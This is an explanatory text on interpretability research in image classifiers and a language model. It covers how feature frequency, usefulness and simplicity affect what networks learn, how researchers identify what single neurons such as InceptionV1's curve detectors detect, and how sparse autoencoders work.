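Elhage and colleagues report that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth. They suggest this is because later features, such as floppy ears, are rarer than early ones, such as edges. The toy model predicts this, but later layers may also have more features to represent, which would lead to more sharing too. InceptionV1 adds channels as it gets deeper, but the number of useful combinations of shapes and textures could grow faster.

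Polysemantic neurons can also arise when a layer has enough neurons for all its features. The feature directions may be at right angles to one another but not line up with the neurons, as in the rotated example earlier. Two features may also happen to start out on the same neuron. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 study of networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random initial weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and noise or a penalty on activity during training could keep them there. Density might matter little in such cases. No one has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained network.

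Researchers can test whether crowding matters by giving a network more neurons. In another 2026 study covered by the same review, researchers split each neuron into several with fewer connections, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. In small logic tasks, the neurons became less polysemantic and accuracy improved. Accuracy also rose in convolutional networks and in classifiers that used CLIP's output. The researchers attributed the gains to fewer collisions between features. But splitting the neurons at random worked almost as well, so the gains don't show which features had been colliding.

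Even the toy results depend on the activation function. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the phase-diagram experiments with other functions and got quite different diagrams. This could matter for vision transformers that use GELU, which, unlike ReLU, wouldn't remove negative interference completely.

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their findings would hold in real networks. They expected superposition and the mixture of single-feature and polysemantic neurons to generalise, but were much less sure about the geometric shapes. A 2026 textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence*, is similarly cautious. It describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

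A more direct test would be to train the same classifier on versions of ImageNet that differ only in how many tigers they contain. If density has the effect the toy model predicts, tiger stripes should share neurons with fewer other features as tigers become more common. Each version would need several networks, since random initial weights can also change which features share neurons.

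## Whether networks learn common features more readily than rare ones

Common properties appear more often in training than rare ones, so we might expect a network to learn common features more readily. In the pentagon experiment, the toy networks dropped a feature once it became much rarer than the others. The effect is harder to test in real classifiers, because a researcher can fail to find a feature for several reasons.

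If a researcher looks for a tiger-stripe feature and doesn't find one, the network may never have learned it, or may represent it so weakly that stripes account for very little of the variation in a layer's activations. The network may also represent stripes well, but in a way that the researcher's tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, failed to detect.

A linear probe, a classifier like the one that finds the stripe direction in TCAV, can help tell these cases apart. If a probe can't recognise tiger stripes, the network probably doesn't store them as a direction. But a successful probe doesn't show that the network learned the feature in training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) could read an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. A fair test therefore compares the trained network with an untrained one.

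### Features shared by twenty networks

In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) studied whether separately trained networks learn the same features. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, each on a different random selection of 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10. On average, the copies classified 84.5% of test images correctly.

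They ran the test images through each network and recorded the activations just before the class scores. They then computed the principal components of these activations, the directions of greatest variation, and counted each of the top 50 as one feature. These 50 were enough to preserve the network's full accuracy.

They then matched features between networks. If two components from different networks rose and fell together across the test images, an algorithm put them in the same cluster. The threshold for a match was the 90th percentile of all correlations. The 1,000 components (20 × 50) formed 680 clusters.

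Finally, they divided each component's values by its largest value and counted the feature as present in an image if the result was above the 90th percentile of all such values. This gives a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones called the interaction tensor. An entry is 1 if a given network has a given feature and detects it in a given image.

A feature's frequency is the number of images in which at least one network detects it. A few features were very frequent, and many others were much rarer. The more frequent a feature was, the more networks had it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that learning works roughly like random sampling, in which a network is more likely to learn a feature that appears more often.

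Images that at least one network misclassified tended to contain more features, especially rare ones, than images that all the networks classified correctly. Images with few features usually showed typical members of their class, while those with many usually showed unusual objects or viewpoints. The results were similar for networks trained on only 10,000 images and for those trained on photographs of house numbers.

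This contradicts an earlier theory, in which images that contain all of a class's features are the easiest to classify. Jiang and colleagues proposed a simple alternative for two classes. Each class has *t*₁ common features and *t*₂ rare ones, and an image contains either *n*₁ of the common features or *n*₂ of the rare ones. A network learns *c*₁ common and *c*₂ rare features per class. It classifies an image correctly if it has learned at least one of the image's features, and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy on images with common features is then

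1 − ½ × C(*t*₁ − *c*₁, *n*₁)/C(*t*₁, *n*₁)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the probability that the network has learned none of the image's features. The formula for images with rare features is the same, with *t*₂, *c*₂ and *n*₂.

| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Features that exist per class | 20 | 180 |
| Features the network learns | 7 | 3 |
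| Features in an image | 5 | 10 |
| Accuracy on such images | 96% | 58% |

With these settings, the paper's defaults, the images with rare features have twice as many features but are much harder to classify. But the model assumes that networks learn common features more readily, so it can't explain why they would.

It did make a successful prediction about how often two networks agree. Merging CIFAR-10's classes into larger ones should barely change the gap between agreement and accuracy, but dividing the images into groups with different mixes of features could change it. The gap was 0.04 or 0.05 however the researchers merged the classes. When they grouped images by how blue they were, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.10. This supports the division into common and rare features, but it doesn't show which features the networks had learned.

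A network can also classify a rare training image correctly by memorising its label. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested a theory that such memorisation is necessary for near-optimal accuracy when a dataset has many rare and atypical examples. They estimated memorisation by comparing networks trained with and without a given image. If 90% of the networks trained with a photograph of a white tiger labelled it correctly, and 20% of those trained without it did, its memorisation score would be 0.7. A high score shows that the networks learned something from that photograph, but not that they have a feature that would fire on other white tigers.

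### How the definitions affect the result

Jiang and colleagues' threshold for counting a component as present fixes the average density of the components at 10%, much as some autoencoders fix the average density of their latents. The differences in density between components also depend on how the values are scaled. If a component has a value of 10 on one image and less than 1 on all the others, dividing by the largest value leaves the others below 0.1, so the feature looks rare.

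The method of counting frequency also partly produces the link between a feature's frequency and the number of networks that have it, because an image counts if any network in the cluster detects the feature. Suppose every component is present in 10% of images. A cluster found in one network then has a frequency of 10%. If a cluster appears in all 20 networks and their detections are independent, its frequency rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the detections are identical, it stays at 10%. Matched components are correlated but not identical, so the real effect lies somewhere between these extremes. Measuring each feature's frequency within single networks and then averaging the results would be fairer.

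At least 360 of the 680 clusters must contain only one component, because otherwise there would be more than 1,000 components. Some of these may be features that only one network learned, and others may be shared features that the method failed to match. For instance, if two features account for nearly equal amounts of variation, principal component analysis can mix them differently in different networks, and the mixtures may not correlate well. Jiang and colleagues got similar results with several matching thresholds, but varying the threshold wouldn't correct for mixing or for the way they counted frequency.

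Principal components are also biased towards common features. If a feature adds 1 to the activations along its direction when present and 0 when absent, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its density. The variance is 0.25 for a feature present in half of images but about 0.001 for one present in 0.1% of them. A rare feature could therefore be missing from the top 50 components even if the network represents it clearly whenever it occurs.

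It is also unclear what the components represent. Random images that shared a component had no obvious visual pattern in common, and the most frequent components appeared in nearly all ten classes. The long tail therefore consists of directions of variation, which may not correspond to properties such as stripes or fur. The frequencies are densities rather than occurrence rates. The study gives some evidence that networks share common features more than rare ones, but the strength of the relationship is uncertain.

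### Changing how often a feature occurs

A more direct approach is to vary how often a property occurs and keep everything else the same. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) did this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using small networks whose inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to report four properties of a list. Two were easy because each depended on a single digit. The other two were hard because each depended on whether the sum of four digits was odd or even. One property of each kind was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%.

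The networks learned to report all four properties perfectly on new examples, but the rarer properties explained less of the variance in the last hidden layer than equally difficult common ones did. The researchers suggest that common features receive more updates during training, so the networks learn them earlier.

However, some of the difference may arise simply because a rare property has lower variance. A property present in 10% of examples has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one present in 50%. If the activations moved equally far for both, the rare property would explain only 36% as much variance. A better measure of strength would be how far the activations move when the property is present.

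In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) removed images from a real dataset. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 10% of ImageNet, about 128,000 images. The two concepts they studied were snakes, which have 17 classes in ImageNet, and the transition from fine to coarse texture that InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors respond to.

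The researchers trained linear probes for each of the two concepts and used TRAK to estimate how much each of the network's training images had influenced the probes' predictions. They then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most influential images, retrained the networks from scratch and trained new probes. Accuracy didn't change for either concept, even with probes limited to a few neurons.

The most influential images in an early layer had snake-like textures, while those in deeper layers showed whole snakes. Probes that could use only a few neurons tended to depend on images with honeycomb patterns, which look like scales.

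This suggests that neither concept depends on a small set of special images. It is weaker evidence on whether rare features are harder to learn. The researchers retrained the networks on fewer images but left the probes' own training images unchanged, so the new snake probes still learned from about 2,200 snake photographs. These probes could probably have recognised snakes from general features for scales and curves, even if the network no longer had a feature for snakes. The test for the texture concept also used only 20 images, so a single mistake would change the accuracy by five percentage points.

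Konz and colleagues found that most images had similar influence, which would explain why removing some made little difference. To test the effect of frequency, researchers would need to remove nearly all images with a given property, then measure both how strongly the network represents the property and whether a probe can find it.

### Concept frequency in a language model

The clearest relationship between frequency and whether researchers find a feature comes from a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the model's activations, then looked for latents for specific chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category.

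For each concept, the researchers gave the model a short phrase naming it and recorded the five latents most active on the last token. The model described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. The researchers estimated a concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. The search sometimes counted other uses of the word, such as the verb "lead" when the concept was the metal.

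Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and very rare ones usually didn't. A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents (those that fired at least once in a large sample of text).

| Latents | Share that never fired | Working latents | One divided by working latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
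| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | About 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

The threshold fell as the autoencoders grew, although the language model stayed the same, so it can't be a threshold for what the model has learned. For example, the model could list all of London's boroughs, but the largest autoencoder had latents for only about 60% of them, so it missed boroughs that the model had learned.

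An autoencoder can also represent one concept with several latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State, which together could identify New York City. How an autoencoder divides concepts among its latents therefore affects which concepts seem to be missing.

The autoencoders' training text closely resembled the language model's, so a concept that was rare in one was usually rare in the other. The researchers therefore couldn't tell which dataset's frequencies mattered. The changing threshold shows that the autoencoder has a large effect, but the language model may also represent rare concepts less well.

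Merullo (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested without autoencoders whether language models represent factual relations, such as the step from a country to its capital, as simple linear relationships. Models did so more often when the two names frequently appeared together in the training text. This link was consistent enough to estimate how often a term appeared in a model's training text, even for a different model trained on different data. The result makes it more likely that frequency affects the network itself, but it is a correlation, and common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways.

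### What a vision version would need

If the rule for language models also held for images, even a small autoencoder should learn a latent for tigers. About 0.12% of ImageNet's training images show tigers, so an autoencoder trained on one activation vector per image would need only about 800 working latents. One with 60,000 working latents should learn concepts that appear in about 20 of ImageNet's 1.28 million images. No one seems to have tested this systematically.

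The nearest example is *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which compares latents with labelled properties of birds and everyday objects. It reports that purple underparts, which very few of the bird photographs show, had no latent of their own. None of the four images retrieved for this property showed it. The paper attributes this to the autoencoder having too few examples to learn from. This is a single case, and it doesn't show whether the underlying network represents purple underparts.

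The same paper also shows why autoencoders of different sizes are hard to compare. Increasing the number of latents from 128 to 4,096 made even an untrained autoencoder match the labelled properties better, because more latents give more chances for a coincidental match. A vision study would therefore need to compare each trained autoencoder with an untrained one of the same size.

A test of this would also need to separate the effect of the network's training images from that of the autoencoder's. For example, researchers could train one classifier on many tigers and another on few, then train two autoencoders on each classifier, one with many tiger images and one with few. If a tiger latent appeared for both classifiers whenever the autoencoder was trained on many tigers, the autoencoder's data would be responsible. If it appeared only for the classifier trained on many tigers, the difference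 would lie in the network. Linear probes could then show whether the classifier trained on few tigers had no tiger feature or only a weak one. The images would need labels for everything they show.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) studies versions of CLIP trained on four collections of captioned images. It compares how often a concept appears in both the images and the captions with how well the network recognises it, and finds that steady gains in performance require exponentially more examples. The paper measures the network's answers, not its internal features, so a failure to recognise a rare bird could mean that CLIP represents the bird badly or that it never learned the bird's name.

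### Usefulness for the labels

Common features may also be more useful to a classifier, which could make frequency look more important than it is. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) compares the influence of frequency and usefulness in a network trained to recognise 205 types of place, such as kitchens and bookstores. People looked at the images that most strongly activated each unit in the last convolutional layer and described what the images had in common. Fifteen units seemed to detect buildings, six detected lamps and nine detected people.

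The number of units that seemed to detect each object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a set of 8,220 fully labelled photographs. It correlated at 0.84 with the number of types of place for which the object was the most informative clue. A bookcase, for example, is a good clue to a bookstore. Usefulness as a clue was a better predictor than frequency, but the two are hard to separate because a common object has more chances to be useful. The comparison leaves out 115 units that didn't seem to detect objects.

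The same study found 15 dog units in a network trained on ImageNet. This could be because so many of the images show dogs, or because the network has to tell the breeds apart. The two explanations are almost impossible to separate with ImageNet, since dogs are common in it because they have so many breed classes.

Hermann and Lampinen avoided this problem by making all the properties equally common. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours with one of ten textures. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks to identify one property, then used linear probes to test how well all three could be decoded. Training generally made the useful property easier to decode than in an untrained network and the other two harder, although the probes still did better than chance. A feature's usefulness for the task can therefore affect how easily it can be decoded, even if its frequency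 stays the same.

Features can also matter without having a class of their own. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), Fel, Béthune and colleagues found many features related to people in a network trained on ImageNet, which has no general class for people. People may still be useful clues to the objects they hold or wear.

### Simplicity

Networks often learn features more readily when they are easy to compute. When Hermann and Lampinen made shape and colour predict the label equally well, the networks represented colour much more clearly than shape. When shape and texture predicted it equally well, they represented shape more clearly. In both cases, the more clearly represented property had also been easier to decode from the networks before training.

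A network may even rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable difficult one. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines a feature's predictivity as the share of examples in which it matches the label. In another experiment with lists of zeros and ones, Hermann and Lampinen gave a difficult feature a predictivity of 0.9 and an easy one 0.8, and the network relied more on the easy one.

To study how simple features are, Fel and colleagues extracted 10,000 of them from the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They then tested how well a linear decoder could recover each feature from earlier layers. A feature's complexity is one minus the decoder's average score for it across the layers. If a perfect score is 1, then in a ten-layer network a feature available in every layer has a complexity of 0, and one available only in the last layer has a complexity of 0.9.

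The simplest features included colours, lines, sky and blurred backgrounds, and the most complex included ears, whiskers and insect legs. Complex features tended to appear later in training. The correlation between a feature's complexity and the time it took to develop was nearly 0.5. By the end of training, complex features also contributed less to the network's decisions.

But whiskers are probably rarer than sky as well as more complex, so frequency might explain some of these results. Fel and colleagues measure a feature's contribution by averaging its effect on a class score over all images, which makes this explanation more likely. A rare feature can look unimportant on this measure even if it determines the predicted class whenever it appears. For example, a feature that changes the score by 2 on 0.1% of images has an average effect of 0.002, while one that changes it by 0.1 on half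 of them has an average effect of 0.05, which is 25 times larger.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how networks learn during training, suggests that networks' apparent preference for simple patterns may be a preference for frequent ones, because simple patterns might be more common in nature or in the data people collect.

Experiments can test this idea by making simple and complex features equally common. One dataset joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Both halves predict the label perfectly and appear equally often, so frequency can't explain a preference for one of them. In a 2020 study, networks seemed to rely entirely on the digit, because changing the photograph had no effect on their answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited the test and found that networks do respond to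 the photograph if only their highest-ranked components are kept, which shows that the harder feature was present but the original test had missed it.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that networks don't always represent the easiest feature to learn most strongly. They trained networks to report an object's colour, shape and texture together. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, and it was the easiest to learn, but ResNets represented shape most strongly even though it was the slowest to learn. When the images contained three objects and each property had only two possible labels, however, the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

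## Identifying what a single neuron detects

Researchers have to know which property a feature represents before they can compare the feature's density with how often that property occurs. One of the most closely studied cases is neuron 3b:379, channel 379 of InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, which responds to curves at a particular angle. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) chose curve detectors as a test case because they fall between edge detectors, which researchers widely accept, and detectors for features such as ears and faces, which many doubted. The mixed3b family has ten curve detectors, each for a different angle, and responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels.

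### How often the neuron fires

The simplest method is to run ImageNet photographs through the network and plot how often each activation value occurs. Before the ReLU, the average value of 3b:379 is about −200, so the neuron is usually far from firing. It fires at 11% of positions, or about 86 of the 784 positions in an average image.

When the neuron fires, it usually fires weakly. Its positive activations follow an exponential distribution, so the share of firings stronger than *k* times the average is e⁻ᵏ. About 37% of firings are stronger than average, but only 5% are more than three times the average. The plot shows the neuron's density at any threshold, but not what makes the neuron fire.

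### Feature visualization

Feature visualization creates an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. It starts from random noise and calculates how the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. It then adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

new image = old image + *s* × (gradient of the activation)

where *s* is the size of the step. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that this alone tends to produce meaningless fine-grained patterns that activate the neuron strongly. One remedy is to penalise fine noise. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, which favours patterns that still work after small changes.

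For 3b:379, the result is reliably a curve. The procedure adds only what raises the activation, so this is evidence that curves cause the neuron to fire and don't just appear alongside the real cause.

A single image can still mislead. One neuron in the next layer, mixed4a, seemed from its image to detect the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several images at once and penalised them for having similar Gram matrices, the same summaries that de Paolis and colleagues used to compare textures. Some of the new images had no eyes, and the set suggested that the neuron mainly detects fur. Real photographs broadly confirmed this, although one showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. The same technique showed that a neuron in mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars, but it produced only curves for the curve detectors.

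Feature visualization can miss whatever activates a neuron weakly, because it searches only for the strongest response. The images it generates may also affect the network differently from photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested this by generating an image for each class score in InceptionV1 and comparing the activations it caused with those caused by photographs of the same class. On a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0, the generated images scored roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network. The paper recommends using feature visualization to suggest explanations, but not to confirm them. The test covered only the final layer's units, so the problem may be smaller for 3b:379, which is much closer to the pixels.

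Real images can also be more informative than generated ones. Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well people could predict a channel's activations after seeing examples of what activates it. People were right 82% of the time with generated images, where guessing would give 50%, and they did even better with photographs.

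### Real images at every level of activation

Dataset examples are real images that activate a neuron to a chosen degree. For 3b:379, researchers sampled images across its whole range of activations, including the negative values that the ReLU sets to zero.

| Value before the ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Clear curves at the preferred angle |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly off angle or otherwise imperfect |
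| Near zero | Straight lines, images without curves, some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

The gradual change from row to row is better evidence than the top row alone that the neuron detects curves. Many of the strongest examples are clocks, so someone who looked only at the top row might conclude that the neuron detects clocks.

Attribution can help to separate the two explanations. The value of 3b:379 before the ReLU is roughly a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, mixed3a:

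value = bias + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

Multiplying a neuron's activation at one position by its weight gives that neuron's contribution there. For example, an early curve detector with an activation of 50 and a weight of 2 contributes 100. Researchers used feature visualization to turn these contributions into pictures, and found that curves in the images caused the neuron being studied to fire.

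This explains only one step of the calculation, and a contribution is informative only if we know what the earlier neuron detects. The weighted sum is also an approximation because it leaves out a ReLU between the two layers.

### Labelling images without seeing the activations

One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without knowing how strongly each had activated neuron 3b:379. The four categories were curves, imperfect curves, images without curves, and curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred angle. The images came in equal numbers from successive bands of activation, each 100 units wide, because a purely random sample would have contained hardly any strong activations.

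The labels matched the activations well, and the strongest activations were reliably responses to curves. But when the researchers weighted each band of activations by how often it occurs, the strong activations almost disappeared from the plot, because activations follow an exponential distribution and strong ones are rare. The table shows what this distribution implies for a neuron that fires at 11% of positions.

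| Activation | Share of positions | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 11% | 100% |
| Above the average firing | 4.0% | 74% |
| Above twice the average | 1.5% | 41% |
| Above three times the average | 0.55% | 20% |
| Above five times the average | 0.07% | 4% |

The last column weights each firing by its strength. Firings more than three times the average strength occur at only about one position in 180 but account for a fifth of the neuron's total activation.

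The researchers used the same weighting for their labels. A category's contribution to the expected activation is the sum, over its images, of each activation multiplied by its probability. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. This weighted measure is a better guide than frequency to how much the neuron affects later layers, because those layers receive its activations, not a count of its firings. It may understate the effect of strong firings, since max pooling passes on only the largest value in each window.

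The remaining 45% came from images that the researcher hadn't labelled as curves at the right angle. Attribution suggested that many of these contained faint curves. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and struggled to tell whether faint curves were real. But this second look wasn't blind, so it is weaker evidence than the original labels.

The labels also seemed to show that most curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all, but labelling errors could explain much of this. If the researcher had mistakenly seen curves in 2% of the images that didn't activate the neuron, those mistakes would make up 1.8% of all cases, more than three times the share of strong firings in the table's fourth row. For this reason, the researchers didn't report what share of all curves the neuron detects.

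Even 800 images can miss a rare second trigger. If something other than curves caused one firing in a thousand, a random sample of 800 firings would have a 45% chance (0.999⁸⁰⁰) of missing it.

### Drawing the curves

Photographs don't come with measurements of their curves, so the researchers also drew curves of known angle and radius. Some of these drawings raised 3b:379's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. The neuron responded to a wide range of radii but only a limited range of angles. The range of angles was wider for tighter curves, because a tight curve turns through more angles within the neuron's window. Colour and whether the shape was filled in made little difference.

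To test whether the neuron responds to any shape with the right orientation, the researchers drew corners made of two straight lines. These activated it less than curves did, and the response grew as they rounded the corners into arcs. Some straight edges also activated it weakly, which makes sense if a straight edge is a curve with infinite radius. The researchers also found a weakness, since a barely visible change in angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

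In a related test, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one curve detector. As that detector stopped firing, the detector for the next angle started. The family of curve detectors covers most angles, and neurons that respond to curves at two different angles help fill the gaps.

Synthetic stimuli test only what someone thinks to draw, and they don't show how often the neuron fires on photographs. The network's weights provide a further check. Olah and colleagues found that the curve detectors combine earlier line and curve detectors in a sensible arrangement, and that later neurons use them to detect circles and spirals. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), curve detectors with hand-chosen weights respond to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the originals. Together, these tests are strong evidence that 3b:379 detects curves, although Olah and colleagues accept that it might occasionally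 respond to something else.

### Network Dissection

These methods take a lot of work for each neuron. Network Dissection (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), the source of the bus-detector labels that Gale and colleagues tested, is automatic. It uses Broden, a collection built by combining several datasets, with labels for 1,197 concepts. The concepts cover scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours, and most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

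The method runs these images through a network and gives each neuron a threshold that it exceeds at 0.5% of positions. It enlarges the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. It then compares the marked pixels with those labelled for each concept, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both sets) / (pixels in at least one set)

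If the neuron marks 500 pixels, the label "cat" covers 700, and 200 pixels are in both, the IoU is 200/(500 + 700 − 200) = 0.2. The real calculation adds up these pixel counts across many images. The neuron gets the label with the highest IoU and counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cut-off as surprisingly low. If the neuron and the concept cover equal areas, an overlap of less than 8% of either area is enough for a match. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs didn't change how networks ranked, but the labels of individual neurons could still be unreliable. The paper also points out that overlap doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron to recognise the concept.

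Some of Network Dissection's labels are clearly wrong. In mixed3b, it matched one neuron most closely with cats, but the neuron appears to detect left-pointing whiskers. It also weakly matched many neurons in that layer that look like curve or boundary detectors with objects that such an early layer probably couldn't recognise. In a network trained on places, it gave the label "crosswalk" to a neuron that a person had labelled "horizontal lines".

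Errors like these are likely when the right label isn't available, and none of Broden's six categories is for simple shapes. People were asked to judge whether the labels described each neuron's strongest activations. For neurons that people had been able to describe themselves, they approved 71% of the labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only 37% in its first.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the method by combining labels with AND, OR and NOT. One neuron labelled "bullring" responded to many kinds of sports field, and its IoU rose from 0.05 with one concept in the label to 0.17 with ten. Another neuron's best short description was "cradle OR bus OR fire escape". It seemed to detect vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

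A low score can be a sign that a label is unreliable. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared labels from ADE20k and Pascal and found one neuron that was labelled a "tent" detector on ADE20k, with an IoU of 0.042, and a "bus" detector on Pascal, with an IoU of 0.279. ADE20k also has a label for buses, and the "tent" score only just passed the cut-off.

Newer methods depend less on labelled images. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses CLIP to match a neuron's activations with words. It named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons using images that contained no dogs.

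### How rarity limits the overlap score

Network Dissection marks about 0.5% of positions for every neuron, so it can't give a high score to a perfect detector of something much rarer or more common than that. If a concept covers a share *p* of all pixels, the highest possible IoU is *p*/0.005 when *p* is below 0.5%, and 0.005/*p* when it is above. The table assumes that every image has labels for the concept's category.

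| Pixels that show the concept | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.5% | 1 |
| 0.04% | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 |

The fourth row roughly matches the earlier estimate for tiger stripes in ImageNet. A perfect tiger-stripe detector would pass the cut-off of 0.04 but get a poor score, and a perfect detector in the first or last row would fail the cut-off. For 3b:379, a threshold of 0.5% would keep only the strongest 1 in 22 of its firings, so the method would exclude nearly all the imperfect curves.

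### Finding examples of rare features

Researchers often judge a neuron by a grid of the images that activate it most strongly. Suppose a neuron detects tigers perfectly, and tigers appear in 0.1% of images. A random sample of 10,000 images contains about 10 tigers, so a grid of the top 16 must include about six images of something else. If those six show zebras and tabby cats, the neuron may look like a detector for striped animals. If they have nothing in common, it may look polysemantic. Printing the activation beside each image would help, because a sharp drop after the tenth image would suggest that the sample contained no more tigers.

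For a common feature, a grid of the top 16 examples shows only unusually strong firings. In a sample of 10,000 positions, 3b:379 fires about 1,100 times, so the top 16 are the strongest 1.5% of its firings. If firing strengths follow an exponential distribution, each of these is more than about four times as strong as the average firing. The grid would look consistent, but it would leave out the weaker firings that make up most of the neuron's activity.

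A larger sample solves the first problem. If tigers appear in 0.1% of images, a sample of about 23,000 has a 95% chance of including at least 16 tigers, and a set as large as ImageNet's training set would contain about 1,300. For much rarer properties, collecting examples deliberately is more practical, along with near misses such as leopards and zebras.

Image generators can also supply rare examples. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) generates images of a proposed concept and measures the hit rate, the share that activate the neuron above a threshold set at its top 1% of activations. But the label "tiger" could get a perfect score for a neuron that detects any striped animal, because none of the generated images would test it on zebras. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests that use only generated images tend to favour labels that are too specific.

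Looking only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly can make a label that is too broad seem correct. If a neuron responds only to pets, these images all show pets, but they also all show animals, so both labels fit. Only images of animals that aren't pets could rule out the broader label. Adding a few random images isn't enough if such animals are rare in the dataset, because the sample probably won't include any.

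People's mistakes also matter more for rare properties. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that paid raters were wrong about 13% of the time when they judged whether an image showed a concept. At that error rate, one person labelling 10,000 images, 10 of which show tigers, would mark about nine of the tiger images and about 1,300 of the others. If two people independently marked the same image, the chance that it showed a tiger would still be only about 4%. With four people, it would be about 67%.

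To reduce the number of labels needed, they sampled an image more often if the neuron's activation and another network's estimate of whether the concept was present suggested that its label would be informative. They then gave these images less weight to correct for this oversampling. This took about a thirtieth as many labels as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

They used this approach to compare five automatic methods for labelling neurons in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. For each label, they measured how closely the concept's presence tracked the neuron's activation across all images, not just those that activated it most strongly. The best method, with an average correlation of 0.19, was the only one designed to explain the full range of activations. Two methods that used language models to describe mainly the strongest examples averaged about 0.12. Even the best short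 label left most of the variation in a typical neuron's activation unexplained.

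## Identifying features with sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are hard to describe with a short label, partly because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate these properties into different latents, which researchers can study with the same methods they use for neurons, such as dataset examples and feature visualization.

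### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher runs many images through a classifier and records the activation vectors at one layer. The classifier doesn't change. The autoencoder then learns to rebuild these vectors in two steps.

The encoder calculates an activation for each latent from the vector *x*:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is a list of weights, *c*ᵢ is a bias, and *b* is a constant vector that all the latents share. A latent therefore works much like an ordinary neuron, but there are usually far more latents than neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) used 24,576 latents for a 768-dimensional layer of CLIP.

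The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction and adds up the results:

*x*′ = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to bring *x*′ close to *x*. With no other constraint, the autoencoder could use most of its latents on every image, and the latents would probably be no easier to interpret than the neurons. One remedy is to add a penalty to the loss:

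loss = |*x* − *x*′|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The penalty acts like a threshold. Suppose a feature is present with strength *a*, and a single latent's direction *d*, of length 1, matches the feature's direction exactly. The loss is then (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if *a* is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a strength of 3 gives an activation of 2.5, and a strength of 0.4 gives 0. Raising λ therefore tends to lower a latent's density on the same images.

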